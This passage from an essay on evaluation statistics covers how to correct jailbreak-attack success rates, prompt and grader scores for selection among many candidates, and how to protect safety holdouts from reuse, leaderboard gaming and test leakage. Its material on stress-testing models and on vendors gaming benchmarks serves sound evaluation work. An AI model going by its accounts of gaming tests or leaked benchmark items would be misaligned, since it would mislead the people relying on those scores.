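An evaluator can also use the binomial distribution directly instead of the normal approximation. An attack with a true success rate of 30% has a 1.23% chance of succeeding at least 23 times in 50 (46%). If the errors of 20 such attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of them scores this high is 1 − 0.9877²⁰, or about 22%. A best score of 46% is therefore weak evidence that the winner is better than the others.

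The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a worthless candidate. A worthless trading strategy has a Sharpe ratio of zero, but a worthless attack could be one that does no better than the average attack, or one that does no better than sending the plain request. If plain requests succeed 10% of the time, the best of 20 attacks that add nothing would score about 18%. A score of 46% would be strong evidence that the attack does better than the plain request, but not that it is the best of the 20.

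It's better to calculate the noise from the number of requests than from the observed spread of scores, because attacks often differ greatly in how well they work. The deflated Sharpe ratio uses the observed spread. If 20 success rates average 30% with a standard deviation of 20 points, its formula puts the threshold at about 68%, which assumes that all of the spread is luck.

Subtracting 12 points from the winner's score is right only if all the attacks are equally good. In the earlier example where the true rates varied by 5 points, the winner scored about 45% and had a true rate of about 36%. Subtracting 12 points would give 33%, which is too low.

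### How many requests would be enough

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues also reversed the calculation to find how much price history a search needs. Chalana gives their result, the minimum backtest length. If a researcher tries N worthless strategies and wants the best one's expected yearly Sharpe ratio to stay at or below a limit L, the number of years needed is about

[(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]² / L²,

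which is always less than 2 ln(N) / L². For 45 strategies and a limit of 1, this gives 2.24², or five years, as in the earlier trading example. A search can still overfit with more data than this.

The counterpart for success rates follows from the formula for the winner's expected excess. If M is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, p is the true success rate and n is the number of requests, the excess is M × √[p(1 − p)/n]. Setting this equal to the largest acceptable excess, x, and solving for n gives

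n = M² × p(1 − p) / x².

For 20 candidates, a success rate of 30% and a limit of 3 points, n is 1.87² × 0.21 / 0.03², or about 810 independent requests. The table gives n for other cases, all with a true success rate of 30%.

| Candidates | Excess under 5 points | Excess under 3 points | Excess under 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 | 320 | 2,800 |
| 10 | 200 | 550 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 290 | 810 | 7,300 |
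| 50 | 420 | 1,200 | 10,600 |
| 100 | 530 | 1,500 | 13,200 |

If the prompts come in families of five with a correlation of 0.5 within families, the evaluator would need about 2,400 prompts instead of 810. But if all the attacks run on the same requests and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, about 410 independent requests are enough.

Few safety datasets are this large, and testing the best attack on new requests takes fewer runs anyway. Running 20 attacks on 810 requests takes 16,200 runs, while running them on 50 requests and then testing the highest-scoring attack on 200 new ones takes 1,200. The score on the new requests isn't inflated by selection and has a standard error of about 3 points. However, 50 requests may be too few to find the best attack.

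### Candidates that resemble one another

Twenty candidates may amount to far fewer independent attempts. If ten of the 20 attacks are rewordings of one another that succeed and fail on exactly the same requests, there are only 11 chances to get a high score by luck. Researchers call this count the effective number of trials.

The effective number of independent candidates can be very small in an automated search. In *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), Gençay had language models propose a hundred trading strategies per search, and the returns of each hundred contained only 6 to 8 effectively independent series.

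One common way to estimate the effective number of candidates uses the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix. For N candidates, the eigenvalues add up to N, and the estimate is the square of this sum divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If the candidates are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the estimate is N. If they are identical, one eigenvalue is N, the rest are zero, and the estimate is 1.

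This can correct too little. For 20 attacks with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it gives an effective number of about 3.5, so the best score expected from luck is about 36%. The earlier formula for attacks that share requests gives the correct figure of 39%, which corresponds to an effective number between six and seven.

An evaluator can also mistakenly correct for shared error twice. When all the attacks share part of their error, that part doesn't affect the spread of their scores. A threshold based on the observed spread therefore already accounts for it, and also reducing the number of candidates used in the correction would make the threshold too low.

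Similarity between candidates should be measured from their results where possible. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin, 2026) describes a commercial platform that instead uses parameter settings to calculate the effective number of strategies. For attacks, prompt wording is a poor substitute for results, because a small change in wording can turn a refusal into an answer.

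### White's Reality Check

The economist Halbert White published a method in 2000 that takes account of correlations without an effective number. His Reality Check tests whether the best candidate truly beats a benchmark. For attacks, the natural benchmark is the plain request with the same number of tries:

1. Subtract the plain requests' success rate from each attack's success rate, and note the largest difference.
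2. Draw a new set of requests from the old ones with replacement, keeping prompt families whole. Use the same draw for every attack.
3. Recalculate each attack's difference on this set, subtract its original difference, and record the largest result. The subtraction removes each attack's measured advantage but keeps its noise and its correlation with the other attacks.
4. Repeat the draw several thousand times. The p-value is the share of recorded results that are at least as large as the difference in step 1.

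The scores of twenty nearly identical attacks will rise and fall together in these draws, so they raise the threshold hardly more than one attack would, and much less than twenty unrelated attacks would.

Adding bad attacks to the list makes the Reality Check too strict, because step 3 treats each one as if it were as good as the benchmark. Peter Hansen's 2005 Superior Predictive Ability test, which Santoni and colleagues describe as a less conservative extension of White's method, reduces this problem. Both tests indicate only whether the winner beats the benchmark, so an evaluator who wants a corrected score needs another method.

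### Correcting a leaderboard by resampling

The method that Xu and colleagues developed for language-model leaderboards also draws tasks with replacement, but uses them to estimate how inflated the top score is. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, which had results for 173 systems on 500 programming tasks. For that benchmark, the correction works as follows:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks with replacement and find the top scorer on them.
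2. Subtract that system's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the 268.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), because scores on 500 tasks have less noise than scores on 268, and subtract the result from the top score.

Drawing fewer tasks helps because two equally good systems rarely have the same score on 500 tasks. If each draw had 500 tasks, this accidental gap would often decide which system won, and the method would underestimate the role of luck. Smaller draws are noisier, so the gap decides the winner less often.

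Xu and colleagues compared their method with three alternatives on 100 simulated benchmarks, where they knew each system's true score. The table shows the errors in the winner's score, in percentage points.

| Correction | Average error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Drawing fewer tasks | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Drawing as many tasks as the benchmark has | 0.46 | 1.62 |
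| Shrinking all scores towards a common mean | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Splitting the tasks in half 200 times | 0.06 | 1.64 |

The method removed 85% of the average inflation but reduced the typical error by only about a fifth. The winner's score is still estimated from a limited number of tasks, and correcting for luck in the selection cannot remove the resulting error.

The correction is less reliable on benchmarks about as small as many safety datasets. On a LiveBench test of instruction following, the researchers ranked systems on 25 tasks and rescored the winner on 25 others. The winner's first score was 7.8 points too high on average, and the correction removed only 4.6 of those points. On a customer-service benchmark of the same size, the correction was 1.6 points too large. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can err in either direction when true differences are about as large as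 the noise.

On SWE-bench Verified, the correction lowered the score of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this 0.9-point correction.

The same draws also show which systems the benchmark can't rank. The top three systems came first in 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of the draws. Xu and colleagues put systems in one tier when their ranges of plausible ranks all share a position, which left 13 of the 173 systems in the top tier, unranked against each other. The tier grows to 29 systems if the ranges are widened to cover 99% of the draws instead of 80%.

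The result also depends on whether the tasks are independent. The 500 tasks come from only 12 software projects. When the researchers let all tasks from a project vary together, the top tier shrank from 13 systems to four, although the estimated inflation hardly changed. With so few projects, neither number is certain, but the difference shows why an evaluator should keep families of prompts together when drawing them.

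Xu and colleagues' results also show how much the 810-request calculation depends on its assumptions. They estimate that about 630 tasks would keep the expected inflation on SWE-bench Verified under 1 point, even with 173 systems, whereas the formula for 20 independent attacks gives 7,300 requests for the same limit. The leaderboard needs fewer tasks because the systems all attempt the same ones and only a few systems are close enough to the top to win by luck.

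### SIREN

Both the Reality Check and the leaderboard correction start from a finished list of candidates. When an automatic optimiser writes new prompts in response to earlier scores, the list itself depends on the data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, developed a method for this situation called SIREN. It requires a second set of data that the optimiser never used:

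1. Let the optimiser finish, then freeze a shortlist of its prompts.
2. Split the new data randomly into two halves.
3. Score every prompt in the shortlist on one half, and give prompts with higher scores more weight.
4. Score the same prompts on the other half, and average these scores using the weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with ten random splits and average the results.

The margin of error is calculated by giving each test item a random weight thousands of times and measuring how much the final score varies. This accounts for both an item's direct effect on the score and its indirect effect through the prompt weights, without rerunning the optimiser.

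Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used 11 language models, four search budgets and two ways of searching for prompts (random search and the optimisation software DSPy). The table compares SIREN with reporting the best score on the new data. "Correct comparisons" counts how often each reported score was correctly above or below the default prompt's score.

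| Questions and search | Average error, best score | Average error, SIREN | Correct comparisons, best score | Correct comparisons, SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

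These results make SIREN look much better than it is, because the errors are measured against SIREN's own target. That target is the expected score of a prompt picked at random from the shortlist, with more weight on better prompts. In these experiments the weights were almost equal. If one prompt in a shortlist of ten scores 40% and the others score 30%, the best one gets a weight of 10.9% and each of the others gets 9.9%. SIREN would report about 31%, practically the average of the shortlist, but an evaluator who plans to use the best prompt wants to know how that prompt will do.

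Zhang and colleagues address this in an appendix by comparing each method with the expected result of its own selection rule. By this measure, the best score was off by an average of 0.22 points and SIREN by 0.24, and each got 165 of 176 comparisons right. Most of the differences in the table therefore come from the choice of target. The real winner's curse was small, probably because there were many test items. One of the law experiments, for example, used 1,001 questions.

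A simulation with 500 test items gives better evidence for SIREN. All the candidates were equally good, so both methods were estimating the same value. With 50 candidates, the best score was 4.3 points too high on average, and its 95% margin of error included the true value only 49% of the time. SIREN's margins included it 94% to 95% of the time.

SIREN can give the best prompt nearly all the weight, but its margins of error then become less reliable when candidates are close in score. In another simulation, these margins included the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when SIREN chose a single winner in each split, compared with at least 93.7% when it used gradual weights.

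SIREN's guarantees hold only if the shortlist is fixed and the second dataset played no part in creating it. An evaluator with such a dataset could instead pick the winner on the first dataset and test it once on the second. SIREN is useful when the evaluator has several finalists and needs the second dataset both to compare them and to report a score.

It also doesn't measure how well the optimiser would do in another run. Zhang and colleagues reran one search ten times on law questions and compared the average result with SIREN's target in the original run. The difference was −0.47 points, but its margin of error ran from −2.98 to 1.89, which is too wide to show that the two are interchangeable.

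### Testing deflation on a recorded search

The finance corrections need an accurate count of trials, which researchers rarely publish. In the trading experiments described earlier, Gencay took the count for the deflated Sharpe ratio from the software's record of each search. During each search, the best Sharpe ratio rose, but the threshold rose faster. None of the models' strategies passed the evaluation, even with up to 100 candidates per search.

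This shows that the correction can be strict, but not that it is accurate, because nobody knew whether any of the rejected strategies were good. The correction also doesn't catch leaks, as the strategy that used the next day's prices showed.

In the later study of searches with a hundred candidates, Gençay applied the threshold during the search instead of afterwards. A strategy counted as a discovery only if it beat the threshold, which the software updated after each trial. The search could then lower the threshold by adding mediocre candidates, because these reduce the spread of scores faster than they raise the expected maximum.

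For example, the 20 attacks score 30% on average, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so the threshold is 42%. If someone adds 20 attacks that all score 30%, the standard deviation falls to about 4.5 points. The expected maximum rises from 1.87 to 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, but the threshold still drops to about 40%. The lower threshold makes the original winner look better, even though the added attacks provide no new information about it.

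Gençay reproduced the effect in a controlled test and showed that two rules prevent it. One sets a minimum for the spread, and the other never lets the threshold fall. Showing the language model the deflated results made it propose near-duplicates more or less often, depending on whether the threshold could fall. For success rates, calculating the noise from the number of requests sets a natural minimum for the spread.

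Of the 37 searches that used the threshold, 36 reported no discovery, while all 16 searches without it reported a strategy. On later data, none of the strategies that either group selected had returns clearly above zero. The correction stopped the searches from reporting weak strategies but didn't help them find good ones.

### Planting strategies that really work

In *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, Zheng (2026) gave five of the 40 strategies in each simulation a real advantage, and so could count wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances. One method always accepted the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio. Another accepted a strategy only if it passed four tests, including a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95, and otherwise accepted nothing.

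A strict test makes fewer mistakes simply by accepting fewer strategies, so Zheng added a control that accepted the top strategy at random, as often as the four tests accepted one. The table shows the results of 400 simulations for each size of advantage.

| Planted advantage per year | Wrong choices, highest Sharpe ratio | Simulations where a strategy passed the tests | Wrong choices, four tests | Wrong choices, random control |
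|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 1.7% | 40% | 100% |
| 20% | 24% | 4.7% | 0% | 20% |
| 40% | 1% | 60% | 0% | 1% |
| 81% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The tests helped most when the advantage was 20%. They accepted a strategy in about 19 simulations, and every accepted strategy was a correct choice. If the tests had only accepted strategies less often, without lowering the usual 24% error rate, the chance of 19 correct choices in a row would have been about 0.5%.

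But the tests found a real strategy in under 5% of the simulations, while simply taking the highest Sharpe ratio found one in 76%. With advantages of 40% or more, taking the highest ratio made almost no mistakes for the tests to prevent.

The evidence for the smallest advantage is weak, even though the gap between 40% and 100% looks large, because the tests accepted only about seven strategies. The random control picks from the same winners as the first method, so its true error rate is 59%, and the 100% must be due to chance with so few strategies.

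Zheng also found that the correction can fail unnoticed. In simulations based on real market prices, the deflated Sharpe ratio at first rejected every planted strategy, however good, because the calculation used total returns and market-wide swings hid each strategy's own advantage. After Zheng subtracted the market's return, the tests found a real strategy in 98% of the simulations where the advantage was largest.

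An evaluator can make a similar mistake by comparing success rates while ignoring that all attacks ran on the same requests. Some requests are easier than others, whichever attack is used. Comparing an attack with the plain request, one request at a time, removes much of this variation. As Zheng recommends for trading, the evaluator should also plant a known winner and check that the correction accepts it.

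### Results on real markets

Santoni and colleagues combined the deflated Sharpe ratio with PBO and three other measures into a score for trading strategies. In simulated markets, the combined score had an AUC of 0.989 for distinguishing strategies with a real advantage from lucky ones. The deflated Sharpe ratio alone reached 0.988, so the other four measures added almost nothing. A score that ignored the number of trials reached 0.986, so correcting for trials barely improved the ranking either. This is expected, because a threshold that is the same for every candidate can't change their order.

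They then tested the score on real market data they hadn't used before, following a plan fixed in advance. Its correlation with later performance was 0.013, indistinguishable from zero. Few of the strategies seemed to have any lasting advantage, so the score had little to detect, but the result doesn't support using it to predict profits.

Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, combined deflation with a sealed holdout to test whether language models could predict share prices from the news. They logged every variant they tried and used the number of variants to set the threshold. They opened the 2026 test data only after finalizing their analysis. No strategy they had registered in advance survived trading costs and the deflated Sharpe ratio.

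They also explored trading conditions that had done well in two earlier periods, some with Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8. These failed on the 2026 data too. Ratios that high would pass most thresholds meant to rule out luck, so the formula alone might not have caught the failures that the sealed data revealed.

### How well the corrections fit safety evaluations

Counting the candidates is the most useful part of the finance methods, and it applies to attacks, prompts and graders with little change. The skewness and kurtosis terms don't apply to yes-or-no verdicts, although they could matter for graders that score on a scale. Safety evaluators also need to allow for related prompts, which these terms don't cover.

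All the corrections fail if the record is incomplete. If the evaluator who tested 20 attacks reports only five, the threshold for luck falls from 42% to 38%, so a score of 41% looks better than luck. A reader could not tell from the five reported results that 15 others were left out. Resampling has the same weakness, because it can only redraw the results of candidates in the table.

The formulas assume that nobody used the test results to create the candidates. Revising prompts in response to scores violates that assumption, and even a complete record doesn't solve the problem. For GEPA, the prompt optimiser that Hu and Tang tested, an evaluator who subtracted the predicted overstatement would still have reported gains 12 and 6 points too high on the two tasks.

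If new requests are available, testing the winner on them is better than any of these corrections, because it works no matter how many candidates there were or how they were produced. A correction is worth using when there are no new requests, the candidates existed before testing began and the ledger is complete. The Reality Check can then show whether the best attack beats plain requests, and the resampling method can estimate how inflated that attack's score is and which attacks are too close to rank. With only 50 requests, the corrected score could still be several points off, so the evaluator should report it with the original score and the number of candidates.

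## Keeping a final holdout usable

A holdout becomes less useful as an independent test when its results reach the people who design the evaluation or the system. If a developer revises a refusal prompt 20 times in response to holdout scores, the holdout is effectively a development set, even if the developer has never read any of the requests in it.

An auditor could score hundreds of systems on one holdout without making it less reliable, as long as nobody who builds or chooses the systems learns the results. The holdout can become less reliable when those people use the results to change or choose systems and then test on it again. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, because each analysis depends on earlier results from the same data.

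### What revision does to the margin of error

If an evaluator fixes a list of candidates before seeing any results, a standard formula limits how far their scores can stray. With probability at least 1 − β, every score is within

√[ln(2M / β) / 2n]

of its true value, where M is the number of candidates and n is the number of independent requests. For 100 candidates, 300 requests and a β of 5%, the limit is 12 points.

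If the evaluator revises candidates in response to their scores, M has to include every possible candidate, as in the earlier example of ten prompts. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) does the same count for exact scores. A score on 300 requests can take 301 values, so there are 301⁹⁹ possible versions of the hundredth candidate. The limit then rises to 97 points and offers no protection.

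Most evaluators will do far less damage than that, but even a simple method can do a lot. Blum and Hardt (2015) describe one in *The Ladder* that also works for graders. Suppose an evaluator has 300 labelled replies, half of them violations, and 100 graders that guess at random. The evaluator scores all 100, keeps the 50 or so that agree with at least half of the labels, and combines them by majority vote. The combined grader will agree with about 63% of the labels, but it will be right only 50% of the time on new replies. With 1,000 random graders, agreement with the labels rises to about 85%.

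Picking the single best grader would give only 57% with 100 graders and 59% with 1,000. Each grader the evaluator keeps has been slightly lucky, and the vote adds up their luck. With k candidates, the inflation from voting grows roughly with √(k/n), while the inflation from picking the best candidate on a fixed list grows with √((ln k)/n).

### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a method called Thresholdout to make a holdout last longer. The evaluator can use the development set freely but can reach the holdout only through software. Someone first sets a threshold, a noise level and a budget. Then:

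1. The evaluator submits a candidate, and the software scores it on both sets.
2. The software adds random noise to the threshold and compares it with the gap between the two scores.
3. If the gap is smaller than the noisy threshold, the software returns the development score. The evaluator learns only that the two scores are close.
4. If the gap is larger, the software returns the holdout score with some noise added, and takes one unit off the budget.
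5. When the budget runs out, the software stops answering.

With a threshold of 4 points, if an attack scores 45% on the development set and 43% on the holdout, the evaluator would usually get back 45%. If it scores 45% and 32%, the evaluator would get back a number near 32%, which would show that the attack was overfit. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person in the data. Here the noise hides the effect of any one request in the holdout, so the evaluator can't learn the holdout's quirks. An evaluator who rarely overfits can query the holdout a very large number of times.

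Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data, where no classifier can be right more than half the time. Each set had 10,000 items, and they selected 500 of 10,000 meaningless variables, using the holdout to check each one. With an ordinary holdout, the resulting classifier seemed over 63% accurate. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%. In a second experiment, where 20 of the variables carried a weak signal, Thresholdout still let them find a good classifier.

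The guarantee needs far more data than this. To guarantee an error of at most 10 points with 95% confidence for 100 candidates, the theorem requires over a million holdout items, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof aren't meant for direct use, and they used a lower threshold and less noise in their experiments. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives a later bound, but at 95% confidence that bound is at least about 4.5 times the threshold, however large the holdout is. With a threshold of 4 points, the bound is at least about 18 points.

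Small sets also produce false alarms. If the development set and the holdout have 300 requests each and an attack's true success rate is 30%, the gap between its two scores has a standard error of 3.7 points. The gap will exceed 4 points more than a quarter of the time even with no overfitting, so chance will use up the budget. Raising the threshold to 10 points would prevent most of these false alarms, but the software would then hide almost any inflation smaller than 10 points.

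### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions in which people submit many entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard. It needs only one setting, a step size:

1. The software scores a new entry on the holdout.
2. If the entry beats the best published score by more than one step, the software publishes its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise, the software repeats the best published score and reveals nothing else.

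Suppose the step is 5 points and four detectors catch 31%, 34%, 37% and 39% of attacks. The published scores are 30%, 30%, 35% and 35%. The designers of the second and fourth detectors learn only that they haven't made a clear improvement. Because the published score can rise only about 20 times, even thousands of entries reveal little about the holdout.

The right step size is hard to guess, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates it. In this version, an entry must beat the previous best by more than the standard error of the difference between them, measured item by item. If two detectors disagree on 20% of 300 requests, the required margin is 2.6 points.

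In a simulation with 4,000 labels, the majority-vote trick badly inflated scores on an ordinary leaderboard but barely affected the Ladder. Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle machine-learning contest with 1,785 entries and 3,600 public test items, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. Because that contest had little overfitting, the result shows that the Ladder does no harm but doesn't show whether it helps.

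On small datasets, a determined competitor can defeat it. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) submitted one-variable models, built on whichever one had last raised the published score, and repeated the process. They tried this on 120 simulated cases, split three ways, in which no variable had any predictive value. After ten rounds, the model's error on the leaderboard data was only about 40% of the error from guessing the average, although on new data it would have done no better than guessing.

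The attack needs unlimited submissions. Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose blurring the published score by averaging it over random resamples of the test data. Competitors with several accounts are another problem. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the Ladder needs data in proportion to the number of accounts and to the inverse cube of the acceptable error, so halving the acceptable error takes about eight times as much data.

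### Whether a few hundred requests are enough

The table compares the guarantees for 100 candidates at 95% confidence. The figures for Thresholdout and the Ladder come from their theorems, and the others come from the formula above.

| What the evaluator learns | Limit on the error with 300 requests | Requests needed for a limit of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, all candidates fixed in advance | 12 points | 415 |
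| Exact scores, candidates revised after each one | 97 points | 54,000 |
| Ladder scores | 50 points | 34,000 |
| Thresholdout scores, budget of one | No guarantee | 1.4 million |
| Yes or no for each candidate | 35 points | 3,700 |
| Yes or no, stopping after three alarms | 18 points | 950 |

A few hundred requests are too few for the guarantees of Thresholdout or the Ladder. With 100 candidates, the Ladder has a modest advantage over unprotected exact scores, and the advantage grows with the number of candidates. With 10,000 candidates, the Ladder would need about 51,000 requests, while unprotected exact scores would need about 8 million.

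The last row uses a simpler method that Dwork and colleagues call SparseValidate. The software answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether the holdout score is more than 10 points below the development score, and stops after a set number of alarms. If it stops after three, the evaluator could have reached about 4 million candidates. The formula depends on the logarithm of that number, so the limit is only 6 points worse than for a fixed list. For small safety evaluations, this is the most useful idea in the theory.

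All of these limits assume independent prompts. If the 300 prompts come in families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, they provide about as much information as 100 independent prompts, and even the limit for a fixed list rises to about 20 points.

### Evidence that reuse often does little harm

The theory describes the worst case, and well-known image benchmarks have held up much better. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had been reusing the original test sets for years. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but the models' ranking barely changed.

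The newer models' lead grew on new images, whereas it should have shrunk if it came from overfitting. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images, not to reuse of the test set.

Mania and colleagues suggest why reuse did so little harm. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. As with reworded attacks, similar models give fewer chances of a fluke than the same number of dissimilar ones. Mania and colleagues calculate that this similarity lets researchers test about four times as many models for the same risk of error.

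ImageNet is also very large. Even ignoring the similarity between models, its 50,000 validation images are enough to keep the scores of about 257,000 models within 1 point of their true accuracy, if researchers choose the models in advance. With 300 images, a single model's score would be within 1 point less than a third of the time.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that in Kaggle competitions, public scores and scores on a hidden final set tend to move together, though both vary a lot. But *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a physics contest in which the team in first place on the public leaderboard finished eighth. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score.

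### The Delft study of tuning on the test set

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (October 2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert of Delft University of Technology measured how much tuning on the test set raises a model's test score. They trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language benchmarks. In each run, they trained one type of model with 30 random settings, then picked the model that scored best on a validation set and the one that scored best on the test set. The gain from tuning on the test set is the difference between these two models' test scores.

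| Benchmark | Average gain from tuning on the test set | Runs with no gain |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.1 to 0.2 points | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 0.7 to 1.6 points | 41% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1.0 to 1.6 points | 13% |

The ranges cover eight types of model on each benchmark. In 20 of these 24 cases, the average gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. When there was no gain, it was nearly always because the same settings performed best on both sets. When every model was tuned on the test set, the rankings stayed the same on three of the five benchmarks, and one pair of adjacent models swapped places on each of the other two.

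Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers are free to tune on the test set as long as they disclose it. I'd emphasize a different point.

Variation between runs averages out, but the gain from tuning on the test set always goes in the same direction. The rankings also held only because every model got the same advantage. On MRPC, the runner-up scored 87.1% with test-set tuning, which would have put it ahead of the leader's 86.2% without it. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that such mixed comparisons favour whoever tuned on the test set.

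They also note that random search is a mild form of reuse because it doesn't use earlier scores to choose the next settings. Methods that use those scores could produce larger gains, as could many research groups reusing one test set for years.

### Why safety evaluations have less protection

Most safety test sets are far smaller than the ones in these studies. If 30 candidates all have a true rate of 30% and independent errors, the highest score will exceed the true rate by an average of about 0.4 percentage points on 50,000 items and about 5.4 points on 300. The Delft results fit this pattern, since the gains on the small language benchmarks were the largest relative to the noise.

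Safety evaluators may also try more candidates than the Delft researchers, who drew 30 settings at random. An automatic prompt optimiser, for example, may score 90 prompts and write each one in response to earlier results. On very small sets, such searches have overstated gains by more than 20 points.

A ranking is more robust when the real differences between candidates are large relative to the noise. The CIFAR-10 models in the Delft study ranged from 92.3% to 95.4%, with a standard deviation between runs of only about 0.25 points. Competing attacks or defences may be much closer together relative to the noise. They may also be less alike than image classifiers, in which case chance would affect their scores less uniformly and they would have less of the protection that ImageNet had.

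Developers and vendors have a reason to make their systems look safe, and some will search for weaknesses in the test. The physics contest shows how quickly this can make a leaderboard unreliable, even when only a prize is at stake.

Finally, many safety decisions require accurate scores as well as a stable ranking. A developer who will release a system only if it answers fewer than 1% of harmful requests needs to measure that rate accurately. On the new ImageNet test set, the ranking held, but every score was at least 11% lower than on the original.

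### Protecting the holdout in practice

The simplest protection is to give the holdout to someone who doesn't build or tune anything, as MLCommons does with its official prompts. But a company that runs its own model can still see the holdout, because its servers receive every prompt. The evaluator needs either a copy of the model to run elsewhere or an agreement that the company won't store or read the test traffic.

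The holder should limit submissions per organisation, not per account, and count failed and withdrawn runs. It should also return as little detail as possible. Rounding scores to the nearest whole point is almost useless against a determined competitor, because Blum and Hardt prove that their majority-vote trick still works when scores are accurate only to within 1/√n, which is 5.8 points for 300 requests.

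A pass or fail reveals much less. With 300 requests, the formula gives a limit of 8 points for one candidate and 11 points for five candidates, each revised after a pass or fail on the previous one. The passing threshold has to be fixed before the first test, because changing it later would be another way to use the results.

Even a careful holder will eventually have to replace the requests. The holder could prepare for this by dividing them into sealed batches at the start. An evaluator with 600 independent requests could make three batches of 200 and open one for each major release. At a true rate of 30%, each batch's score would have a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for all 600 together. Running one unchanged system on the old and new batches shows whether the new requests are harder.

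The final result should come from a single run on a sealed batch, and the evaluator should promise beforehand to publish it. Without that promise, a developer can test several versions on sealed batches and show only the best result.

### Private tests with selective publication

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Users keep submitting new prompts, so there is no fixed test to memorise. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies were testing many private versions of a model and publishing only the score of the version they chose. It counted 27 from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release.

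Singh and colleagues measured the effect by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A company that could pick the higher score would have gained several places in either case, even though the first two models were identical.

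LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error and that a simulated gain of 100 points depended on an arbitrary assumption. It estimates that the best of 50 private versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this excess disappears as new votes arrive. It adds that any company may test several versions and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

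LMArena is right that the simulation doesn't establish the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for it, about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for 20 in another. But overlapping margins of error don't answer the criticism, because choosing the higher of two scores that differ only by chance produces the winner's curse. With margins as wide as those of the two copies, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high. New votes correct this, but if the old votes stay in the average, an equal number of new ones removes only half of the excess.

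Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. As of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allows companies to test several private versions, but Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough new votes come in after release.

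A private safety benchmark has the same weakness if a vendor can submit 27 versions of a detector and publish one result. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of private versions, and allowing perhaps three versions at a time. The holder of a safety benchmark could at least publish how many versions each vendor submitted.

### Test items inside the models

Limiting what evaluators learn doesn't help if the model has already been trained on the test. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported how often this happens in four base models (models not yet trained to be assistants). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. They counted a test item as leaked only if the model then reproduced another complete question and its reference answer, neither of which was in the prompt.

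They did this for 20 benchmarks. The table shows the share of leaked problems on HumanEval, a programming test, and the average score on all 20 before and after marking leaked items wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 74% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
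| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

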